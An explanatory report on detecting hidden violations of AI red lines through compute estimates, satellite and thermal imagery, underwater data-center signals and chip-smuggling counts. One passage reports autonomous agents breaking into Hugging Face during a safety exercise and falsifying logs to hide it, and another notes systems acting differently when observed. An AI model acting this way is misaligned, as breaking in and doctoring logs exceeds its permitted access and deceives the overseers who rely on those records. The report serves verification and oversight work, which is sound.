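# Detecting and proving hidden violations of AI red lines

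## What is a red-line violation in AI, and why would someone hide one?

An AI red line is a limit on AI activity, or on the effects of AI, that an agreement, law or public commitment forbids anyone to cross. Examples would be a ban on training models above an agreed size or on using AI to attack power grids. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, applies the term to conduct "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Some violations are open, as when a government announces that it no longer accepts a limit. Hidden violations are harder to deal with and are the main focus of verification, which means gathering and judging information to decide whether a party is keeping to a rule.

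Suppose two rival states have each promised not to train an AI model above a certain size. One of them notices a large new building on the other's territory, next to an electrical substation big enough for a small city. Nobody has declared the site or will say what it is for. Before the observing state can call this a violation, it needs answers to four questions.

- **Did something happen?** The building exists, but it may be half finished or standing idle.
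- **Was AI involved?** A smelter, a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary cloud-computing site can also need a great deal of power.
- **Who is responsible?** The owner could be the army, a ministry or a private firm, and the firm could be renting the machines to a foreign customer.
- **Does it break the rule?** The machines may be training a model below the limit, or running models that already exist, which the promise allows.

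Evidence that answers one question may not answer the others. A photograph may prove that the building is there without showing the size of any model. A leaked plan for an oversized model would be directly relevant to the rule, but it would not show that anyone had carried out the plan.

### Compute, chips and training runs

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. In a training run, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers while processing huge amounts of data. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total arithmetic operations. The processing power it needs is called compute, and it comes mostly from specialized chips that companies install by the thousand in data centers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

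The size of a run follows from a simple product:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. If the agreed limit were 10^26 operations, 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak would reach it in about 29 days, and 10,000 would take about 290 days. Even with a perfect count of the chips in the mystery building, the rival would know only how fast they could compute, not the total number of operations, which is what the promise limits. The rival would also have to know how long the chips ran and what they were used for, since the same chips can serve a finished model to its users, which engineers call inference.

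Compute is still the best physical means investigators have of monitoring AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the reasons. Frontier AI requires compute, and the amount needed for training has doubled about every six months for a decade. It sits in large facilities that outsiders can notice. Inspectors can count it and governments can withhold it, but they can't do either with algorithms. Few companies supply it, and one of them, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board thinks verifiers could confirm the amount, location and allocation of compute now or in the near future. They cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings, which even its developers struggle to do.

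A limit on compute only indirectly limits what models can do. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes a closed session in London in December 2025, where experts warned that better algorithms may deliver the same abilities with much less compute. A state could then comply with the compute limit and still build the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

### What the line is drawn on

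Writers usually sort red lines into unacceptable uses by people and unacceptable behaviors by AI systems. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* illustrates the difference with surveillance. A law may forbid people from using AI for certain kinds of video monitoring, while a behavioral line would forbid an AI system from spying through webcams even when doing so would help with a legitimate request. When looking for evidence, it is more useful to ask whether a line prohibits an activity, a capability or behavior, or an effect.

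An undeclared training run violates a red line on activity. It leaves physical and commercial traces, such as chip purchases, construction, electricity demand, and employees who know what they worked on. The violator can't control many of these traces, and they can appear before any harm occurs. This makes timely detection possible, meaning early enough for a response to prevent the violation's main benefit or harm. However, lawful data centers produce nearly all the same signs, which can cause false alarms.

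Violations of red lines on capability or behavior leave evidence mostly inside the developer's own systems, in test results, activity logs and the model itself, so someone without access may see nothing. The lines also need precise wording. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, self-replication is a comparatively good candidate because copying is an identifiable act. Power-seeking is a poor candidate. The article suggests defining it as an action that gives the system a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future, but an AI agent that rents a bigger server for a legitimate job might also meet that definition. The article proposes requiring developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines, but says that for many current language models they "probably" could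 not.

Showing that a model can do something also takes different evidence from showing that it has done it. Logs may show that a system has copied itself, but someone has to test it to find out whether it can. A clean result proves less than it seems to, because a system may act differently when it detects observation. The London participants noted that researchers had already seen advanced systems do this. The rule against advising on weapons of mass destruction raises another difficulty, according to the World Economic Forum publication, because whether advice really helps depends on what the user already knows and intends.

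Violations are easiest to detect when the red line bans an effect, such as AI-run cyberattacks that cause serious losses. Victims report outages, and investigators can collect malicious code and network records. This evidence quickly answers the first of the four questions. The next two are harder, because the damage alone rarely shows whether an AI system or a human team did the work, or who directed it. By the time investigators have this evidence, the harm has also already happened.

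### Who would hide a violation

A state that secretly breaks a limit gains the advantage of the forbidden activity while its rivals continue to hold back. It also delays sanctions or a matching build-up by those rivals. States can also break limits out of fear, and the London participants thought that governments would resist military limits because they expected restraint to leave them behind. The participants also expected governments and companies to invoke national security and to present superficial human oversight as compliance.

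Governments can also have innocent reasons for secrecy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, since disclosing basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity may reveal other strategic information. A government that refuses to explain a building may be hiding a lawful military program, so its refusal is a reason to investigate further but only weak evidence of a violation.

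Hiding a violation can help a company keep a product on sale, avoid fines or lawsuits, and avoid a delay while competitors advance. Firms also have real trade secrets, which honest and dishonest firms alike will cite as a reason to keep an auditor out. If a company also deceives its own government, that government may deny the violation in good faith.

Some companies may not need to hide a violation, because they wrote the limit themselves. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, says the thresholds in company safety policies are often weak or vague, so they are easy to reinterpret when the next model arrives. One of its examples is fairly exact. In the version it quotes, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until specified safeguards exist if AI produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains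 that pace for several months. This is measurable in principle, but OpenAI holds nearly all the information needed to measure it.

The last party that might hide a violation is an AI system acting against its instructions. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents, which ran on OpenAI models, falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Even a system without fear or ambition can benefit from concealment, because people stop or correct activity that they notice. This complicates verification, since the operator may sincerely believe that no violation occurred and be wrong. The operator's logs, normally among the best evidence, may come from the system under suspicion.

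### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

Scientists had proposed a rule against exactly this kind of deception two years earlier. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, gathered in Beijing. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, took part. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five lines, which it calls a non-exhaustive list:

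- No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly approved this and helped with it.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- None should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
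- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines.

Most of these lines concern what a system can do, so evidence of a violation has the same problems as other evidence about capabilities. The cyberattack line concerns both capability and effect. The deception line protects the evidence for all the others. The statement also calls on governments to register training runs above certain thresholds, and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. It doesn't specify how large a run must be to require registration or how large a loss counts as "serious". The scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically according to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

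The Global Call followed in September 2025 and has far more backers, with over 300 prominent signatories and 90 organizations by its own count. It calls on governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It deliberately endorses no particular list, but gives examples ranging from nuclear launch decisions and mass surveillance to self-replication. Its organizers want any treaty to contain clear prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee both. Their model for technical checks is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Leaving the list open probably helped to attract signatures, but it also postponed the drafting, which determines whether compliance with a rule can be checked.

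### Which lines bind anyone in December 2026

The EU has set the firmest red lines. Article 5 of its AI Act has outlawed practices such as social scoring and workplace emotion recognition, with limited exceptions, since February 2025. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. On 2 December 2026 the Act also began to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Act treats the dangers that concerned the scientists in Beijing differently. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks such as loss of control, cyber offense and chemical or biological incidents. A model is not illegal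 merely because it has a dangerous ability.

The European Commission's AI Office is the nearest thing to a verification body for such models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A provider that returns incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, so covering up a violation can itself be an offense. A July amendment added powers to inspect certain AI systems, which Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* compares to those of competition regulators. The office's resources are modest, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff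 at 36. The EU AI Act also does not cover military AI, so the office cannot investigate a rival state's secret military program.

The United States and China have only understandings on military AI. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, and not AI, should control nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a wider agreement on military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he referred both to human involvement in "any military decisions" and to human involvement in any "major military operation". Those are very different rules, and no text settles which one applies, since VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found the agreement in none of the written statements after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed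 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work in practice. Compliance with even a clear text would be hard to check, because an outsider can rarely tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

Broader diplomacy has produced calls and timetables. UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November with a plan to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces a September text in which 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution able to "enable verification". That text binds nobody and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China,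 Britain and France are not among the signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. France did join the declaration of 9 November, in which six states and ten companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree on a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year, a timetable that would run well past the Global Call's deadline, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

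None of these instruments caps the size of a training run, so the promise in the opening example is still hypothetical. If two states made that promise tomorrow, no existing international body would have the right to enter the unexplained building and count the chips. The rival would first have to rely on what it could observe from outside, beginning with satellite images.

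## What can satellites and heat sensors show about a data center?

The state that noticed the unexplained building would start with its national technical means, the satellites and other sensors it uses to watch other countries without their cooperation. Little of that work is public. Most of what outsiders know about observing data centers comes from researchers and companies using commercial satellites, so governments may be able to see more than published work suggests.

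### Optical, radar and thermal images

An optical satellite photographs reflected sunlight. Its resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) lists commercial satellites with a resolution of about 30 centimeters. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites offer free images with 10-meter pixels, which show cleared land and the outline of a new building. At 50 centimeters, an analyst can make out most of the equipment around a large data center, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. To see the small fans on some cooling units, an analyst needs a resolution finer than 30 centimeters.

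That equipment matters because the halls are large, flat-roofed buildings with little else to identify them. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the nonprofit research institute maps data centers, lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top; rows of backup generators beside the hall; and a substation, which looks like a gray yard full of electrical gear. If an analyst sees only trucks and loading bays around the edges, the building is probably a warehouse. Most of these rules of thumb come from American sites and do not always apply elsewhere, since substations in China and the Gulf are often indoors.

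Optical cameras don't work at night or through cloud. Radar satellites work in both conditions because they send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, and the best commercial ones resolve details about 25 centimeters across. They could follow construction through a cloudy season, but the Federation still lists radar tracking of data centers as a subject for future research, so there is little published experience with it.

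A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, which depends on their temperature. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat that it must release outdoors, so heat is the most direct sign from above that a finished site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly.

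Until recently, poor resolution limited satellite thermal imaging. The thermal pixels of NASA's Landsat-8 are about 100 meters wide, so one can cover a whole building. The British company SatVu launched a sharper commercial sensor in 2023, although Glaser and Niemeyer had expected in 2021 that none would appear in the medium term. SatVu's current satellite, HotSat-2, has been in orbit since March 2026 and resolves 3.5 meters. A thermal image published by SatVu (2025), which sells such images, shows which chillers and transformers were under load at a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. Thermal images can also show that a building that looks finished is not yet running. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures*, another vendor's account, describes a 50 MW building with a reported startup date of October 2025. Its rooftop cooling units were all in place, but a drone with a thermal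 camera found them uniformly cold.

### From cooling equipment to computing power

Epoch AI has made the most thorough public attempt to estimate power and computing capacity from such images. Its staff usually learn of a site from news reports, company statements or permits, and then buy images of it. One of its researchers explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that they focus on cooling because it is a good guide to power, which is a good guide to computing capacity.

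The analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products then gives the heat that each unit can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other IT equipment)

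IT power here means the power that goes to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water capacity listed in a permit for the same site converts to about 212 MW.

Omaha was a good case. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity can be up to twice the model's figure, or as little as half, because the same machine removes different amounts of heat depending on how its owner runs it. A photograph shows how many fans there are but not how fast they are designed to turn. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but it had used the same comparisons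 to tune the model, so they are not an independent test. A wider analysis suggests that four in five of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error than either of these. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. It caught the mistake because that figure was far too high for a building of that size, but it might have missed a smaller error of the same kind.

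Estimating computing capacity from power adds uncertainty, because a satellite can't see which chips a data center uses. Unless the owner has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was acquiring about three months earlier. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it uses Huawei's own chips. An analyst who assumed Nvidia chips, at roughly 10 MW per 10,000 H100s, would have estimated about twice that computing capacity.

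At 40% of peak, 81,000 H100-equivalents would reach a limit of 10^26 operations in about 36 days. If the estimate of 81,000 were off by a factor of two in either direction, the time would be 18 or 71 days. The rival state can therefore establish from even a poor estimate that a site of this size could break the limit within a few months, but not that it has done so.

### Which sites the method misses

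Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that its map covered 15% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably missing because the project began with the United States and prioritizes the largest sites, not because anyone is hiding it. But Epoch AI warns that the many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute, and that some sites are too obscure to appear in the news or in any database. A search that starts from news and permits will tend to miss those sites. Large data centers can also be hard to identify. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips, although Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power.

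In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the limit of reliable satellite detection much lower, at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They argue on physical grounds that large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and that a bank of them looks odd beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. A 1 MW site uses the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW facility fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The empirical support is thinner, coming from one small open test of an image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

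The 10 MW and 100 MW figures are compatible because recognizing a data center in an image is much easier than finding the right image. Commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometers a day, while a human analyst can review about 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024). Software can narrow the search, but the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers without knowing where to look, since the buildings may look too generic. A permit or an informant that reveals the location can therefore help more than a sharper camera.

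Small sites can't be ignored. As calculated earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days, so a patient violator could break that limit with a site at the edge of what satellites reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they would not rule out a state concealing sites of between 10,000 and 100,000.

### Ajman and Memphis

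The Federation of American Scientists used satellite imagery to check what companies and officials had said about two sites. The first was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site, so the claim was accurate.

On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and images from late May and June show them still working on the foundation layers. The metal framework looks incomplete even on 22 August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also first promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then later gave December 2026 as the date for the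 initial phase.

Khazna appears to have exaggerated its progress, whereas a government hiding a violation would understate it. Comparing dated images with dated statements works the same way in both cases. Ajman was an easy case, however, because the developer had announced the project and many images were available.

The second site was Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's xAI. The analyst could see three substations in the picture. The local utility had published the capacity of one as 150 MW, and another was about the same size, which suggested a further 150 MW. The utility later confirmed plans for that amount.

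The more serious discrepancy concerned the gas turbines xAI had installed to generate its own electricity. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed 35 from an airplane. The mayor of Memphis then said only 15 of them were running. Days later, a thermal camera on a second flight showed 33 of the 35 giving off significant heat, according to the center's *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*. The company began removing turbines after the public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, under a new permit for 15.

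The photographs showed how many turbines there were and the thermal images showed how many were hot, but neither could show how many were legal. The Federation counts 15 as permitted, while Floodlight's *A different set of rules* describes more than 30 as unpermitted. The decisive images came from an airplane, although the Federation thinks a satellite could have counted the turbines too. A rival state could keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace and would probably not publish its permits.

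xAI's next data center nearby, Colossus 2, gave researchers a chance to try a different sensor. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the United States every hour. Its pixels measure about 2 by 4.5 kilometers, far too coarse to show a turbine. The researchers averaged two weeks of readings at a time, rotated them so that the wind always pointed the same way, and subtracted the pollution present before the plant existed. They then corrected the results using monitors at seven other power plants, because the satellite method had been reading low by a factor of about 1.8.

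Gauld and colleagues first detected a plume in December 2025. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour, about 19 times the 47 they expected from the permit. The permit covered 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls, but the plant was still relying on temporary turbines, most of which had no controls. The timing is more useful to a verifier than the total, because the readings show roughly when the plant started and suggest that only part of it was running for a while. But the method worked because emissions were so high, and Gauld and colleagues say they would have detected nothing at the expected 47 kilograms an hour.

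### Heat and sound under water

A state might try to hide its chips from satellites and heat sensors by putting them in the sea. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and a Chinese company runs commercial ones off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 MW, compared with 0.24 MW for Microsoft's capsule.

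All of that power ends up as heat in the water. How much the water warms depends on how much of it flows past:

temperature rise = heat released per second ÷ (heat needed to warm 1 cubic meter by 1 °C × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

For calm water, the study assumes a current of 0.005 meters per second, a cluster 300 meters wide and mixing down to 35 meters, so 52.5 cubic meters of water flow past the cluster each second. Warming one cubic meter by 1 °C takes about 4.18 million joules, so 150 MW raises the temperature by 0.68 °C. In summer, a warm upper layer may keep the heat within the top 10 meters, which would increase the rise to about 2.4 °C.

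| Conditions | Heat | Current | Width | Mixing depth | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm water, fully mixed | 150 MW | 0.005 m/s | 300 m | 35 m | 0.68 °C |
| Calm water, summer layering | 150 MW | 0.005 m/s | 300 m | 10 m | 2.4 °C |
| Moving coastal water | 200 MW | 0.17 m/s | 100 m | 10 m | 0.3 °C |

Sea-surface temperatures vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the steadier ocean basins. A rise of 0.68 °C is only moderately larger, so one warm reading would prove little, but a warm patch that stayed in the same place for months would be hard to attribute to natural variation. In the last row, the signal is about as small as the noise, and most coastal currents are well above 0.17 meters per second. Teague and colleagues chose assumptions that work against each conclusion, using the lower power and the widest cluster for calm water, and the higher power and a very dense cluster for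 moving water. The results are still only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the formula spreads the heat evenly and a real plume would be patchy.

Sharper thermal cameras don't solve the problem, because accurate sea temperatures require two infrared channels, which together correct for moisture in the air. HotSat-2 works in a different band, and the satellites that have both channels produce much less detailed images. Researchers have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and discharges at one point on the surface.

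Sound is somewhat more promising. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply (100 or 120 hertz), and the study estimates that a listening device could pick up the cluster from about 5 to 20 kilometers away. The device would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. The US Navy's long-range listening network can detect sources of less than one watt of acoustic power at several hundred kilometers, but it relies on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound well. Existing underwater data centers sit in about 35 meters of water or less. Even a clear detection would be ambiguous, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum. To confirm what was there, investigators would probably need to scan the seabed with sonar from a small underwater vehicle, which Teague and colleagues think a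 treaty would have to allow explicitly.

Building the cluster would be much harder to hide than running it. The study assumes that only 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pressure vessels. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables required. Optical and radar satellites can monitor the yards and track the ships, including any that switch off their tracking signals. This helps only if somebody is looking at the time, and a cable laid before an agreement began might go unnoticed.

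Maintenance would give investigators another chance to find an underwater cluster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. To fix many common faults in such clusters, someone has to unplug or clean a part by hand, so an underwater cluster would need either a lot of spare equipment or regular visits from ships. For these reasons, Teague and colleagues think underground sites, or sites that pass for ordinary industrial buildings, are a likelier risk, even though heat and other traces may make those sites easier to find once they are running.

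### Power use does not reveal purpose

Suppose the rival has images of the building from the first clearing of the land, has counted the cooling units, and knows from thermal images that they are hot day and night. It can then say with some confidence that the building uses, for instance, 150 MW, but this doesn't show whether the building is an AI data center. The chillers and transformers in the Rockdale image were plainly in use, but they served a bitcoin mine. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds, and may struggle even to tell a data center from other industrial buildings.

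Other clues can make it more likely that a site is used for AI, such as ownership by a known AI company or an old construction image showing how many rows of racks the builders planned for. But these clues don't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving an existing one, or whose work they are doing. Epoch AI notes that even when its analysis of a building is perfect, it sometimes doesn't know who uses the computers, because the rental contracts are often secret. Of the four questions the rival began with, images can answer the first well and give partial evidence on the second and third. On the fourth, they can sometimes rule out a suspected site, since a building that stays cold is not training anything. Confirming the suspicion would take other evidence, such as chip counts, electricity records or access to the site.

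### How nuclear sites compare

Governments have used satellites to check nuclear agreements since the 1970s, and the method works very well for some nuclear facilities. According to Glaser and Niemeyer, a reactor big enough to support a small weapons program produces about 30 MW of heat and has a distinctive layout. Analysts have discovered several secret reactors during construction, even where the builders tried to disguise them. Heat also helps analysts tell whether a known reactor is running. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which analysts used high-resolution thermal images to conclude that a dormant reactor in North Korea was probably operating again.

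Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, are far harder to find. They are small, look like many other buildings, use little electricity and need no cooling infrastructure. A large AI data center is easier to detect than a centrifuge plant because it inevitably uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. It is harder to identify than a reactor, because there are hundreds of lawful buildings like it. It also has no chemical emissions that identify it. Plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that clearly indicates that activity, while the nitrogen oxides at Colossus 2 could have come from any gas-fired power station.

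Glaser and Niemeyer also observe that it is much easier to verify that a nuclear plant has shut down than to verify how much it is producing. If the same holds for AI, satellites would be more useful for checking an agreement to switch off a particular data center than for checking a limit on the size of training runs.

Nuclear treaties also made satellite monitoring easier. In the SALT agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment against them. The later START treaty let each side ask the other to open the roofs of its garages for mobile missile launchers and display the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them. No AI agreement contains similar terms, so a government can currently shield a data center from view without violating one.

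## Can hidden AI computing be found through chips, electricity and people?

The rival state could start by tracking AI chips, because even a perfect photograph of the unexplained building would not show what is inside it. If the state knows how many AI chips exist and can locate nearly all of them, any covert data center, wherever it is, must be running on the rest.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

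This method is called chip accounting, and its core is a subtraction:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips located − chips scrapped

A gap doesn't prove a violation, because chips break and companies keep poor records. But if the figures are right, the gap is an upper bound on covert compute, and investigators can use it to decide which shipments to look into.

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Buildings may be hard to find, but only a few companies make the chips, so the supply chain is easier to watch. Chips are also closer to the activity an agreement would regulate. As engineers get better at linking chips at different sites, many small data centers may be able to do the work of one large one. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor buildings, but expect the chip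 count to be more reliable.

To count the chips, inspectors first establish where they are on a given date, using owners' declarations, visits to data centers and factory records. After that, they only have to make sure no chip leaves unnoticed. Security cameras could do this now, if governments let inspectors in. A less intrusive option is to check each chip's location by having it respond to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response means the chip is near the server that sent the signal. This method needs better protection against tampering than current chips have, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could respond from somewhere else.

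The count also has to be extremely accurate. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An inventory that missed 1% of them would leave about 220,000 uncounted, enough to reach the hypothetical limit of 10^26 operations in about 13 days running at 40% of peak performance.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers took to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been getting around the restrictions. This smuggling is probably the best public test of how well outsiders can count hidden chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total smuggled both from chips that disappeared from legal trade and from chips on sale in China.

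The first estimate starts with a dozen alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and news investigations. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90%. In the larger of the two, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) notes that the co-founder among the accused has pleaded not guilty.

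In the other large case, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it cataloged the company's equipment. The missing chips, about 50,000, were mostly newer, faster models, so Epoch AI counts them as 111,000 H100-equivalents. Comparing the two counts shows that these chips weren't where Nvidia looked, but not that they went to China. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

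Epoch AI then applies a discount because some allegations may be false or exaggerated. It assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate overall and adjusts individual cases. For example, the Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but other passages suggest that at least half of the total did. The model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

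The last step is to divide by the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Nobody knows this share, and it matters most to the estimate. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It expects a higher detection rate for smuggling than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%.

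The first estimate depends heavily on the guessed detection rate. Its median is 530,000 H100-equivalents, which at a detection rate of 25% implies about 130,000 detected chips that the model treats as real and delivered. The same 130,000 would imply a total of about 1.3 million if investigators had detected 10% of the smuggling, but only about 160,000 if they had detected 80%.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Using a middle value for each, 75 sellers handling 1,600 chips apiece would sell 120,000. Epoch AI then adds the chips that never pass through this market, about 18% of the total by its estimate, which brings the example to roughly 146,000. The evidence for the number of sellers is fairly weak. The Wall Street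 Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

| | Chips missing from legal trade | Chips on sale in China |
|---|---|---|
| Starting evidence | Alleged cases, about 282,000 H100-equivalents | Number of sellers × chips per seller |
| Share assumed visible | 25% (range 10–80%) | 82% (range 57–96%) |
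| Median total through 2025 | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90% range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging thousands of random draws from each, with more weight on the first. This gives a median of 660,000 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because an extreme draw from one estimate is usually paired with a less extreme draw from the other. The narrower range is justified if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but both methods rely on some of the same brokers and news investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

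Earlier estimates are close to this one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to project a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's second method also follows the think tank's, so the three estimates are not independent and their agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

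### What this means for a treaty's starting inventory

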